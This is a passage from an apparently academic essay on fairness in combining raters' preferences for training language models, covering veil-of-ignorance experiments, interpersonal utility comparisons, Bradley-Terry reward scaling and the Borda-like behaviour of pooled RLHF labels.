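Developers can also set a zero point without discussing it. In *GTAlign*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a model on the geometric mean of two scores, one for the user's welfare and one for the model's own. They prefer this to adding the scores because the geometric mean is zero if either score is zero, so a high score on one can't make up for a zero on the other. This protection depends on where each scale puts zero, which here follows from how they score answer quality, costs and the model's reasoning.

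## What people choose behind a veil

Harsanyi and Rawls reasoned about an imaginary chooser, but since the 1980s researchers have asked real people to choose without knowing whose place they will take. The results seem to conflict. Groups choosing a rule for distributing income mostly rejected both maximin and simply maximizing the average. In life-and-death dilemmas, people who imagined being behind a veil were more likely to favour saving more people or more years of life. People choosing a rule for an AI assistant from behind a veil were more likely to favour helping the worst-off.

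### An average with a floor

*Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) tested whether people behind a veil would unanimously agree on a principle, and whether they would choose the difference principle. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) pooled 98 such sessions from universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw.

Each session brought together five students, who read about four principles. They could maximise the lowest income, maximise the average income, maximise the average above a guaranteed floor, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between richest and poorest. The booklet illustrated the choice with yearly household incomes. The last column here assumes that the five classes are equally large:

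| Distribution | Lowest class | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $13,000 | $24,000 | $27,000 | $32,000 | **$21,600** |
| 2 | $13,000 | $17,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 | $28,000 | $20,000 |
| 3 | $14,000 | $16,000 | $21,000 | $24,000 | $31,000 | $21,200 |
| 4 | **$15,000** | $16,000 | $19,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $18,200 |

Maximising the lowest income selects distribution 4, and maximising the average selects distribution 1. A floor of $14,000 selects distribution 3, and a maximum gap of $15,000 selects distribution 2. Moving from 3 to 4 adds $1,000 to the lowest income and takes $10,000 from the highest.

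In the standard version, the students took a test on the principles and then made four choices alone. After each choice they drew a slip from a bag to learn their income class, and earned $1 for every $10,000 on the slip. Then the group discussed the principles, usually for about 25 minutes, and tried to agree on one by secret ballot. The students did not know how many income distributions might come up or what these contained. If the group agreed, the experimenters drew a distribution that fitted its principle and placed each student in a class at random.

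Of the 81 groups that made a choice, about 78% chose the average with a floor, ten chose the plain average, and one chose to maximise the lowest income. Seven other groups, all in Poland, failed to reach the required unanimity. The experimenters there stopped at the first impasse instead of letting the discussion resume.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer varied the design to see whether the result depended on its details. In some sessions they made the low incomes lower and the high ones higher. In others they gave each student $40 and had the group choose how to distribute losses from it. In others still, they removed every mention of justice from the instructions. The 78% figure covers all the versions.

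The transcripts give some idea of the students' reasons. Many worried about people going hungry or being unable to afford an education, but they also thought that a high floor would weaken the incentive to work. One student wanted to be rich, but without "the feeling that there are people hungry." Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher R. M. Hare, who compared a floor to fire insurance. We insure a house because losing it would be a calamity, but that doesn't justify giving up large gains to slightly improve an outcome that is already acceptable.

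The groups agreed much less about how high the floor should be. The average floor was between about $10,300 and $11,300 at the three North American sites, and $19,700 in Warsaw.

The winning principle resembles restricted utility, the theory Rawls found hardest to argue against. His case for maximin also required alternatives that the chooser would find intolerable, but the lowest class in the example would have earned $1.20 under the worst distribution and $1.50 under the best. The experiments are therefore a poor test of his argument for equal liberties. They are more relevant to the difference principle, which he defended mainly on other grounds, and the students showed almost no support for it.

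The result counts less against Harsanyi than it appears to. Frohlich and Oppenheimer treat maximising average income as his principle, but he wanted to maximise average utility. If utility is the logarithm of income, distribution 3 has the highest average utility, so Harsanyi's observer would choose the same distribution as a group that set a floor of $14,000. Nobody's marginal utility falls that much over a few dollars, but the students often talked as if they were choosing for a whole society.

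### Raising the cost of the worst outcome

Later experiments on money also found little support for maximin. In *Justice, What Money Can Buy*, Teng, Wang and Yang cite two in which 13.7% and 9% of participants followed the difference principle. They suspected that the experiments used the wrong stakes. Rawls was concerned with primary goods, and a participant who earns a little less in a laboratory does not lose any of these.

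In their own experiment, they tried to reproduce such a loss. About 200 students in Taiwan chose how to divide money between two positions before learning which one they would occupy. The most unequal division gave 240 units to one position and nothing to the other. Each step towards equality took 20 units from the first and gave only 10 to the second, until both had 80. Then everyone earned 30 units for each on-screen slider they moved to its exact midpoint. In a practice round, students completed an average of 12.7 sliders with a numerical scale on the screen and 5.6 without one.

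In one version, everyone saw the scale, and 14% chose the equal division. In another, only people who had received at least 75 units saw the scale, so only the equal division let people in both positions see it. In that version, 54% chose the equal division.

This supports Rawls's view that people become more protective of the worst position when it threatens something they need. But it doesn't show that they follow maximin instead of maximising expected utility. Based on average scores from the practice rounds, someone who chose the equal division could expect to earn about 461 units in total, compared with 395 for the most unequal one. Teng and colleagues estimated each student's expected utility and found that 22 of the 33 who chose equality were also maximising their expected utility. Harsanyi had said that maximin gives reasonable results in this sort of case.

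A follow-up removed the threshold and let the advantage in the slider task grow gradually with a person's share. Of 40 students dividing only this advantage, 35% chose the equal division, compared with 21% of 38 dividing only money. This difference is much smaller than in the first experiment, and it is weak evidence because the samples were small. The large effect in the first experiment seems to have come from the threshold, below which people lost something important all at once.

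### Dilemmas about life and death

In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) asked participants to reason from behind a veil of ignorance before making a moral judgment. One of their dilemmas was the footbridge case, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a bystander into its path. Participants first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six people, so they would have a five in six chance of surviving if someone pushed the bystander and a one in six chance otherwise. After saying what they would want for themselves, they judged the ordinary version of the case. They approved of pushing more often than people who had not done the exercise. The researchers found similar effects in a medical dilemma, a policy for self-driving cars and a real choice between donating to a more effective charity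 and a less effective one.

To check whether merely thinking about probabilities had caused the change, the team asked 735 people about a car that could save nine pedestrians by killing its passenger. Some first imagined a one in ten chance of being the passenger, and others a nine in ten chance. Those with the one in ten chance, which made them equally likely to be any of the ten people, later approved more of saving the pedestrians than the others did.

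In 2020, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues applied the veil-of-ignorance exercise to a shortage of ventilators (*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, 2021). In their case, a hospital has one ventilator left. A 65-year-old arrived first and a 25-year-old moments later, and whoever gets it will live to 80. In the larger of two studies, with 1,256 participants, 61% of those who had done the exercise thought it acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient, compared with 53% of the others. Among people aged 60 or over, the share was 62% with the exercise and 33% without it, while among those under 31 it hardly differed. Only 37 of the older participants had done the exercise and passed the comprehension checks. With those who failed included, the shares for the older group were 55% and 33%.

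The veil seems to have reduced the effect of older people's own interests on their judgment. It is less clear that these studies favour Harsanyi over Rawls, because in these dilemmas both the sum and maximin select giving the ventilator to the younger patient. Whoever gets the ventilator lives to 80, while the other patient dies at 25 or 65. Saving the younger patient therefore gives more years in total, and the shorter of the two lives lasts 65 years instead of 25.

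In the footbridge case somebody dies whatever happens, so maximin leaves a tie. Leximin breaks the tie in favour of pushing, because then the second worst-off person survives. Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that their findings support consequentialism, the view that outcomes determine what is right. The findings may weaken the appeal of "first come, first served", or of a ban on killing one person to save five, but they give no reason to prefer maximising total welfare to maximising the welfare of the worst-off person.

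### A principle for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) compared the two principles in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*. Across five studies, they recruited 2,508 people in the UK to play a game about harvesting trees. Each participant joined a group of four, whose fields ranged from sparse to dense, and earned a bonus for each tree in their own field. (The other three players were computer programs, though in four of the studies participants thought they were human.) The participant chose one of two rules for an AI assistant that would add to the harvest: help the most disadvantaged players, or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the densest fields. Only some participants knew which field was theirs when they chose.

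In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 9.3 times as high behind the veil, but the estimate was very imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6). Two larger studies found odds ratios of 2.6 and 2.2, which are probably more accurate. An odds ratio of 2.6 would raise the share choosing to help from 50% to about 72%. In one of these studies, participants harvested the trees themselves by moving a figure around a screen, so the effect doesn't depend on reading a description of the game.

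After the harvest, the researchers gave each person a new field and asked which rule they would choose for another, hypothetical round. Some people would now lose money by keeping their earlier rule. Among these people in the second study, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the disadvantaged kept that rule after moving to a better field. Only 29% of those who had chosen behind the veil to maximise the harvest kept theirs after moving to a worse field.

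When the researchers replaced the descriptions of the rules with "Principle A" and "Principle B", the veil no longer had a significant effect, even though participants still saw charts of who would get what. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need a verbal description to reason about a moral principle. The word "disadvantaged" itself may instead have prompted sympathy. The veil may also have had an effect that the analysis, with only 196 people, was too small to detect.

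### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict comes from the different options the studies offered. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students could choose a floor, and most did. Weidinger and colleagues offered only two rules, so someone who wanted a floor had to choose between helping the disadvantaged and maximising the harvest. They recommend testing mixed rules, such as a floor, and rules that give everyone equal benefits. Equal outcomes may well be popular, since Hosseini and Khanna (2025) report in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* that people asked to divide goods fairly, without any veil, often minimise inequality. In the dilemmas about lives, helping the greater number also protected most of those who stood to die. All these choices are compatible with wanting to protect the worst-off without giving them absolute priority.

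What people know about their odds also affects what they choose. Huang and colleagues stated the chances exactly, as Harsanyi's argument requires, while Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups knew much less about the distributions they would face. Teng and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Gerber, Nicklisch and Voigt that varied how much people knew about their social position. People wanted more redistribution when they had partial or no information than when they had full information. That fits the idea that people dislike unclear chances as well as risk. But a dislike of unclear chances can't be the whole explanation, because Weidinger and colleagues' participants knew that their fields were assigned at random and still favoured the disadvantaged.

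The kind of harm also limits the possible answers. A group dividing money can raise the lowest income a little and keep most of the average, but a ventilator can't be split between two patients. A person judging one emergency can see who gains and who loses, while a group choosing a standing rule has to prepare for distributions it hasn't seen, which makes a guaranteed minimum more attractive. The experiments differ in several of these respects at once, so we can't tell from them how much each one matters.

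It is also uncertain whether people behind a veil are being fair or just careful. In Weidinger and colleagues' first study, attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness in people's explanations accounted for 51%. But people wrote those explanations after choosing, and someone who has just helped the disadvantaged will naturally call that fair. An experiment by Kameda and colleagues, which *Economics of the community mechanism* describes, suggests that people are being careful. Participants divided money among three other people and also chose lotteries for themselves, and the two sets of choices matched closely. Those who raised the lowest share for others tended to pick the lottery whose worst prize was highest.

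Harsanyi and Rawls both try to derive impartiality from ignorance rather than from a prior commitment to fair distribution. If participants choose a rule because they already think it fair, the veil may help them think clearly, but the rule doesn't follow from rational choice under ignorance.

### What a majority choice can establish

Frohlich and Oppenheimer thought that a principle gains some ethical standing if people from different backgrounds all reach it under impartial conditions. In the same version of the experiment, all 14 North American groups and 9 of 12 Polish groups chose a floor, despite clear differences in the students' finances, ambitions and attitudes to luck.

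But Harsanyi and Rawls made claims about what someone ought to choose under stated conditions, and the students didn't meet those conditions. They knew their own talents and values, and they were choosing for an afternoon. Even under perfect conditions, Harsanyi could reply that a group that rejected the highest average utility had made a mistake. To answer him, we would have to examine his premises, and counting more groups wouldn't help. Neuman (2026) similarly argues in *Justice After Identity* that people's preferences are evidence about how an AI system should behave, but that they can be misinformed or depend on the question's wording.

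Rawls thought we should adjust our principles and our considered judgments about cases until they fit together, so a judgment that survives reflection has some weight in moral argument. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* adds the complication that the same biases about unclear risks influence both our choices behind a veil and the intuitions we use to check a theory. Agreement between those choices and intuitions therefore supports the theory less than it seems to.

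The evidence is more useful for Rawls's argument about the strains of commitment, which is partly about psychology. The 66% and 29% in Weidinger and colleagues' study are roughly what he would have predicted, since people who lost out under the maximising rule were much less willing to keep it. But the two groups had chosen different rules, so they may also have differed in how committed they were. Participants also gave up only a small bonus in a hypothetical round, which is very different from accepting a worse position for life.

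The experiments give a developer some guidance about what users might accept, although none asked people how a model should combine conflicting ratings. When people could choose an average with a floor, it was the most popular rule, but it differs from the sum, Nash and worst-group objectives. Applied to policies P, Q and R, it selects P if the floor is 1, Q if it is 2 or 3, and R if it is 4. The developer would still have to choose the floor, and the groups in Warsaw set theirs nearly twice as high as those in North America.

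## What must be comparable between raters, and what ratings reveal

The calculations with policies P, Q and R depend on the assumption that a score of 4 means the same for group 1 as for group 2. A developer who fits a separate reward model to each group has no obvious justification for that assumption. Each model predicts only its own group's choices, and nothing in the fitting puts the two groups' scores on a common scale.

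Harsanyi and Rawls both knew that their principles required interpersonal comparisons. The sum, Nash and worst-group objectives each need a different kind of comparison, and raters' choices between pairs of outputs provide less information for making these comparisons than the fitted numbers appear to.

### What each objective requires

Policy P gives the two groups scores of 10 and 1, Q gives them 7 and 3, and R gives them 4 and 4. The table shows which policy each objective selects after simple changes to these scores. The Nash zero points are 0 except in rows that change them.

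| Change | Sum | Nash | Worst-group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | Q | R |
| Add 5 to group 2's scores and to its zero point | P | Q | Q |
| Add 5 to group 2's scores only | P | P | Q |
| Multiply group 2's scores by 4 | R | Q | Q |
| Add 12 to every score | P | P | R |
| Take the square root of every score | Q | Q | R |

Adding 5 to group 2's scores raises every policy's total by 5, so the sum still selects P. If we instead multiply group 2's scores by 4, moving from P to R gives group 2 a gain of 12 rather than 3. That outweighs group 1's loss of 6, so the sum no longer selects P. Choosing by the sum therefore requires that we can compare the groups' gains, but not that we can tell which group is better off.

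The worst-group objective needs score levels to be comparable between groups. Adding 5 to group 2's scores raises them to 6, 8 and 9 under the three policies. Group 1 then becomes the worse-off group under Q and R, and Q replaces R as the policy with the highest minimum. The objective doesn't depend on the sizes of the gains. Taking the square root of every original score changes all the gaps but keeps the scores in the same order, so R stays first.

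The Nash objective needs a zero point for each group but no common unit. Multiplying group 2's scores by 4 multiplies every product by 4, so the choice stays the same. If the zero points stay fixed, adding any constant above 11 to every score changes the choice from Q to P.

Economists express such requirements as invariance conditions, which list the ways of rewriting people's utilities that must leave the ranking of options unchanged:

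- **Comparable gains (sum):** replace each uᵢ with aᵢ + b × uᵢ. The multiplier b is positive and the same for everyone, while the constant aᵢ can differ between people.
- **Comparable levels (worst-group):** replace each uᵢ with f(uᵢ), where f is any increasing function and is the same for everyone.
- **Fixed zero points (Nash):** replace each gain uᵢ − dᵢ with bᵢ × (uᵢ − dᵢ). The positive multiplier bᵢ can differ between people.

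### How the available comparisons narrow the choice of rule

Measuring each person's utility more precisely doesn't help by itself. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one social ranking. He proved that no rule can work for every possible set of rankings while following unanimous preferences, having no dictator, and ranking any two options only by how people fare under those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). As Baccelli (2022) explains in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, Sen proved in 1970 that the result still holds if each person has a utility that measures the size of their gains, as long as nobody can compare one person's utility with another's. So even a developer who measured every rater's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility perfectly couldn't satisfy all of Arrow's conditions without comparing utilities between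 raters.

Under Arrow's independence condition, the rule can use only two numbers per person when it ranks two options. We can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order by changing the zero and unit of the person's scale, so only the order carries information. Comparing the sizes of a person's gains takes at least three numbers, as d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) point out in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*.

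They then ask which rules become possible when some comparisons between people can be made. They keep independence and also require the rule to treat people alike and to favour any change that benefits someone and harms nobody. If gains can be compared but levels cannot, the only rule that meets these conditions is to maximise the sum of utilities.

For two groups, the proof starts by subtracting 4 from group 1's scores and 1 from group 2's, so that P becomes (6, 0) and R becomes (0, 3). These subtractions can't affect the ranking, because levels aren't comparable. If the rule treats the groups alike, (0, 3) is exactly as good as (3, 0). And (6, 0) is better than (3, 0), because group 1 gains and group 2 loses nothing. So P must rank above R, as it does under the sum.

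The same reasoning leads to the Nash product if we fix the zero points and let each group's unit vary. If we divide group 1's scores by 7 and leave group 2's unchanged, P becomes (1.43, 1) and Q becomes (1, 3). If the groups count equally, (1.43, 1) is as good as (1, 1.43), which is worse than (1, 3), so Q must rank above P. This justifies the product without Nash's bargaining conditions, but only if the zero points mean something. d'Aspremont and Gevers show that if each person has a separate unit and the shared zero can be anywhere, we again have no comparisons between people.

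Now suppose that only levels are comparable. Under P and Q, the four scores in rising order are 1 and 3 for group 2, then 7 and 10 for group 1. An increasing function can turn these into 1, 2, 3 and 1,000, or into any four rising numbers. A rule that uses only levels must therefore always favor the worse-off group in conflicts of this form or always favor the better-off group, whether the better-off group stands to lose 3 or 997.

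If we rule out always siding with the better-off and give no influence to people who are indifferent between all the options, we get leximin, the version of maximin that breaks ties. The key step comes from Peter Hammond, who credited Steven Strasnick. Many later derivations, including Kevin Roberts's 1980 work, which Marchant cites in *Utilitarianism without individual utilities*, also rely on invariance conditions.

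Even if a developer can measure only gains, it doesn't follow that they ought to add them up, because being unable to tell who is worse off isn't a reason to think it doesn't matter. These theorems can obscure this by making a moral question look technical. d'Aspremont and Gevers recognise that the sum's indifference to how utility is distributed comes straight from the invariance condition. They also think that anyone who accepts interpersonal comparisons should naturally accept comparisons of both levels and gains. In that case the sum and leximin are both still possible, as are other rules such as Buchak's, which uses levels to rank the groups and gains to weigh them. A developer can use the theorems to work out which objectives the data could support, but choosing among those still takes an argument about fairness.

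### Pairwise choices don't reveal who is worse off

Adding 5 to all of group 2's rewards changes none of the choices that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, so no number of comparisons could show whether to add it. But adding it changes the worst-group choice from R to Q.

Zhong and colleagues deal with this by adding a fixed constant to every group's rewards. The constant is larger than the absolute value of any original reward, so every score is positive and the products make sense. They acknowledge that the constant cancels out of every comparison, that a different constant might lead to a different best policy, and that their guarantees hold only for the constant they fixed. If 10 were the largest possible reward in our example, the constant would have to exceed 10, and any constant above 11 would make the Nash objective select the same policy as the sum.

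Using the same constant for everyone doesn't make the groups' levels comparable either. Suppose a reward model scores answers only by their length. Group 1's reward rises by 1 for every hundred words and group 2's falls by 1. The developer must choose between an answer of 100 words and one of 300:

| Length measured from | 100-word answer (groups 1, 2) | 300-word answer (groups 1, 2) | Worst-group choice |
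|---|---|---|---|
| 0 words | 1, −1 | 3, −3 | 100 words |
| 400 words | −3, 3 | −1, 1 | 300 words |

Both versions predict the same choices, because in each one group 1 prefers the longer answer by 2 and group 2 prefers the shorter one by 2. But the worst-group objective selects opposite answers depending on where the developer starts counting words, and adding a shared constant to all the rewards wouldn't change that. A real reward model uses thousands of features that nobody chose by hand, so the developer may not notice that there is a starting point.

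One possible remedy is to measure each group's reward relative to its score for the model before preference training. The worst-group objective then helps whichever group has gained least from training. This aim is coherent, but it differs from helping the worst-off. If the starting model already suits group 1 very well, that group may gain little from further training and so count as the group most in need.

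### The scale of a reward reflects consistency

Harsanyi's sum doesn't require comparing levels of utility between raters, but it does require a common unit. Reward gaps don't provide one, because their size reflects only how reliably people choose one output over the other.

Suppose both groups care equally about getting the answers they prefer. Group 1's raters choose the better answer 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2. Group 2's raters are more rushed and choose it only 62% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.5. Group 2's preferences therefore count for a quarter as much as group 1's in the sum. Paying group 2 to work more slowly could change which policy the developer trains.

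Disagreement within a group has a similar effect. If 60% of a group's members always choose one answer and 40% always choose the other, the group's reward model learns a gap of about 0.4 between the two answers, however strongly each member feels. A group that agrees on a minor point of style can have a much larger gap.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare fixing an obvious spelling mistake to replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Raters would choose the improved answer almost 100% of the time in both cases, so the formula gives both improvements about the same value. Whitfill and Slocum add that most datasets compare any given pair only once, which is too little to estimate how often raters would choose each answer.

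Large gaps are especially hard to measure. With a gap of 10, a rater should pick the less preferred output about once in 22,000 choices. No ordinary dataset could distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 20, though the larger gap would double the group's influence on the sum.

One can still argue for using consistency as the common unit. Argenziano and Gilboa argue in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (2018) that people's choices alone can support interpersonal comparisons. They take up the economist Francis Edgeworth's 1881 suggestion to count the smallest differences each person can notice. If a just noticeable difference is one where a person picks the better output 75% of the time, it corresponds to a Bradley–Terry reward gap of about 1.1 for everyone. Adding up these rewards would then amount to adding up noticeable differences.

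This gives the sum objective a clear meaning, but it makes a person's influence depend on how small a difference they can notice. A copy editor might notice ten steps of improvement between two drafts that look identical to most readers, but hardly care which one the model produces. The developer would need a moral reason to give the editor's preference more weight, and the choice data can't provide one.

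### What pooling the labels adds and removes

Developers who pool everyone's labels avoid comparing separate reward models, but they still compare different people's preferences. Pooled training follows the Borda count, in which an option gets one point from each person for every option that person ranks below it.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with five people choosing a colour. Two of them rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. A model trained on the pooled choices therefore favours red, although three of the five like blue best. If we remove green, blue wins by three votes to two.

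The Borda count violates Arrow's independence condition, because its ranking of red and blue depends on where people rank green. Baccelli argues that relaxing independence is a way of allowing interpersonal comparisons. Here, two people rank green between red and blue, which the Borda count treats as a sign that they prefer red to blue more strongly than the other three prefer blue to red. If everyone's options were equally spaced in utility, with the same spacing for each person, the Borda points would be proportional to utilities and red would have the highest total utility.

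For language models, this is a poor measure of strength. Suppose we replace green, the third option, with a paraphrase of the red answer that everyone likes slightly less than the original. Red again beats blue by 7 to 6, because the options include two versions of red. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-duplicates are common, since a model asked for several answers often produces the same one in different words. The number of versions depends on how the developer sampled the answers, not on how much anyone cares.

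Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the Borda count with maximal lotteries. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the options so that no other assignment would beat it in a head-to-head vote on average. It selects blue in their example, and adding a copy of red wouldn't change that. They prove that Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy against its toughest opponent, approximates this rule. This is an improvement for someone who wants majority rule, but it may not be for someone who wants the highest total utility, because a majority with slight preferences can still outvote a minority with strong ones.

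The 70–30 example from *The Sign Estimator* shows that pooling has the same problem. If the option is worth 1 to the majority and −M to the minority, its average utility is 0.7 − 0.3M, which is below the alternative's 0 whenever M is above about 2.3. But the pooled choices barely respond to M:

| M | Average utility of the option | How often users choose it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 59% |
| 3 | −0.2 | 53% |
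| 10 | −2.3 | 51% |
| 100 | −29.3 | 51% |

The majority make up 70% of the raters and choose the option 73% of the time, so its share never falls below 51%. The harm from pooling therefore has no upper limit.

The paper also calculates each user's influence on a pooled reward, under a simplifying assumption about which outputs raters compare. A user's weight depends on p × (1 − p), averaged over the comparisons, where p is their probability of choosing a given output. This is 0.25 for someone who chooses at random, 0.09 for someone who picks the same side 90% of the time, and 0.01 at 99%. A user's weight therefore shrinks as their preferences get stronger. Separate reward models give consistent groups too much influence if consistency is a bad measure of importance. Pooling has the opposite bias, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

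A better algorithm can't fully solve this. With M at 10, users choose the option 51.2% of the time. They would choose it just as often if they all had the same slight preference for it, worth 0.047. The average utility is −2.3 in the first population and 0.047 in the second, but a dataset with one anonymous choice per user looks the same for both. *The Sign Estimator* cites a more general 2025 result by Gölz and colleagues that no method can always recover average utility from such data.

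Researchers therefore measure how large the loss can get with a method's distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. *The Sign Estimator* reports that the best-known methods keep this ratio within a constant factor, and Halpern and colleagues credit Nash learning from human feedback with the best possible guarantee. The guarantee limits the worst-case loss but doesn't ensure that the method chooses correctly in any particular situation. In the 70–30 example, a method that follows pairwise majorities still selects the option that the 30% strongly reject.

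Recording who made each choice would help more. If the same users compare the two options repeatedly, the developer can see that some choose one option 73% of the time and others never choose it. The developer can then identify a minority with a strong objection, but still can't tell whether M is 10 or 100.

### Asking how much it matters

Another response is to collect data on preference strength directly. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that uses only ordinary pairwise labels can always find the model a developer would like best. In their example, one model corrects a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another improves two less important answers by 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three prompts, but the first is far more valuable.

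Five labellers stated how much they would pay, out of a fixed imaginary budget, to replace one answer with another, and made over 25,000 such judgments. They said this took about 6% to 10% longer than just choosing an answer. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on the choices. Some advantage was expected, because only the first model had trained on the kind of number it had to predict. But if choice frequencies already captured strength of preference well, the difference should have been much smaller.

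Whitfill and Slocum say they are trying to satisfy one set of preferences, the developer's, not to combine different people's. This matters because they divide each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the amounts vary. Changing the unit this way is harmless for a single person, but with several people it amounts to assuming that everyone's preferences are equally strong overall. Doing the same with the scores for P, Q and R roughly doubles the weight of group 2's scores relative to group 1's, and the sum then selects Q instead of P.

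Another common rescaling gives each group's worst option 0 and its best option 1. P then scores 1 and 0, Q scores 0.5 and 0.67, and R scores 0 and 1. Q has the highest sum, product and minimum, so a developer who rescales this way would select Q under any of the three objectives.

This rescaling has the same weakness as the Borda count. Suppose we add a policy that scores 4 for group 1 and −20 for group 2. Nobody would choose it, but it stretches group 2's scale so much that P, Q and R now score 0.88, 0.96 and 1 for that group. P again has the highest sum, so a group's influence depends on how bad an option the developer happened to include.

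People often choose faster when their preference is stronger, so response times can also indicate strength. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each person's choices by speed and trains the reward model to give larger gaps to the faster ones. In simulations, this matched the accuracy of ordinary training while using 61% to 83% as much data. Because some people are quicker than others, the method compares response times only within similar sets of choices, such as those made by one annotator. It therefore reveals which of Ann's preferences are strongest but leaves open whether Ann's are stronger than Bob's, and by Sen's theorem this isn't enough.

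### Empathy, primary goods and their equivalents for ratings

Harsanyi thought that people make interpersonal comparisons all the time through what he called imaginative empathy. He would compare his pleasure in a new car with a friend's pleasure in a new sailboat by imagining that he had taken up sailing himself.

In a chapter of the book that Fleurbaey and colleagues edited, the economist Robert Sugden accepts Harsanyi's assumption that people share the same basic psychology but doubts that it is enough. Even if Harsanyi can accurately imagine the friend's reaction to the sailboat, he must still compare it with his own reaction to the car, and someone who imagined both just as accurately might compare them differently. Harsanyi needs every rational and well-informed judge to reach the same answer, but Sugden finds no reason in Harsanyi's work to expect this.

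Rawls had raised a related objection. We can judge whether someone else's income or social position would suit our own plans. But when two people have different aims, we have to rely on our own idea of a good life to say whether one's whole life is better than the other's.

A developer could imitate Harsanyi by asking a panel to read raters' explanations and judge who would lose more from each output. This would probably work for the spelling mistake and the medical advice, since almost anyone can see which matters more. It would be much less reliable for the user who writes about a loss, when some people want a religious reply and others a secular one. Panel members would have to weigh a believer's disappointment against a non-believer's discomfort, and their own beliefs would likely influence the result.

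Rawls compared people's primary goods instead of their satisfaction. He imagined one person who is content with milk, bread and beans, and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. The second person needs more money to be equally satisfied, but Rawls held that this gives them no claim to it, because people are responsible for their own preferences.

The equivalent for a language model would be a list of things that users need from it whatever their aims. Accurate information seems an obvious candidate, as do answers instead of unnecessary refusals, and responses in a language the user reads well. A developer can measure how often the model makes factual errors for each group without asking how upset those errors make anyone. The worst-off group would be the one the model serves least well by these measures, so the comparison of levels that the worst-group objective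 needs would have a definite meaning.

The developer would still have to decide how many refusals are as bad as one factual error. Sugden notes that Rawls has the same problem even with income, because comparing purchasing power between economies with different prices requires choosing which prices to use. The list would also leave out most disagreements about length, tone and religion. Rawls might consider that an advantage, since a preference for elaborate answers looks rather like a taste for expensive wine. But then much of what raters disagree about would not affect who counts as worst off, and the developer would need another way to settle it.

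Sugden suggests a compromise that uses people's own preferences but expresses them in terms of something everyone wants. In his example, Ranulph's favourite pursuit is hauling a sledge across Antarctica. We may have no idea how much pleasure this brings him. But if he regards it as just as good as having £500,000 a year to spend at ordinary prices, we can compare that sum with other people's spending power without imagining ourselves in his place.

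For ratings, the common unit could be waiting time or messages from a monthly allowance. A developer could ask how many extra seconds a rater would wait for the answer they prefer, and scale each group's rewards to match the times its raters give. This would make units comparable, as the sum requires, but not levels, which the worst-group objective requires. Sugden admits that choosing reference prices is partly arbitrary and can favour some ways of life over others. Waiting time has the same drawback, because a person with a free afternoon can wait much longer than a person with a deadline, even if the answer matters less to them.

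## Whether ratings express interests, tastes or judgments

Suppose a developer could compare one rater's rewards with another's. They would still need to know what the rewards measure. Imagine that a user asks a model what to do about a parking fine. One answer explains how to appeal, and the other suggests paying. Four raters might all prefer the first answer, but for different reasons:

| What the rater means | Reason | What the rating expresses |
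|---|---|---|
| It serves me better | "I have a fine like this, and an appeal could save me money." | An interest |
| I like it | "It has a friendlier tone." | A taste |
| It is truer or more ethical | "It gives the right deadline." | A judgment |
| It is better for other people | "If more people appealed, the city would issue fewer unfair fines." | A concern for others |

All four raters produce the same label. Harsanyi and Rawls were mainly concerned with interests, so their arguments apply most directly to the first rater.

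In practice, many ratings are judgments. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that developers usually ask raters whether an output meets a standard such as helpfulness, harmlessness or truthfulness. A rater can answer without wanting the output or having any use for it. On this view, RLHF uses people's answers as data from which a model can learn an approximation of the standard, rather than aligning the model with anyone's preferences.

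### Combining interests and combining judgments

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists votes, preferences, judgments and welfare among the things a group might combine. In 1977 Sen argued that economists had been using one framework for problems that need different treatment, in particular combining people's interests and combining their judgments.

A city that divides a budget among its districts combines its residents' interests. What residents can claim depends on how much they would gain and perhaps on how well off they already are. People who live elsewhere have no claim, however wise they are. By contrast, when a panel of doctors decides whether a scan shows a tumour, it combines judgments, and each doctor's opinion should count according to how likely it is to be right, regardless of how poor the doctor is or how much they would hate to be outvoted.

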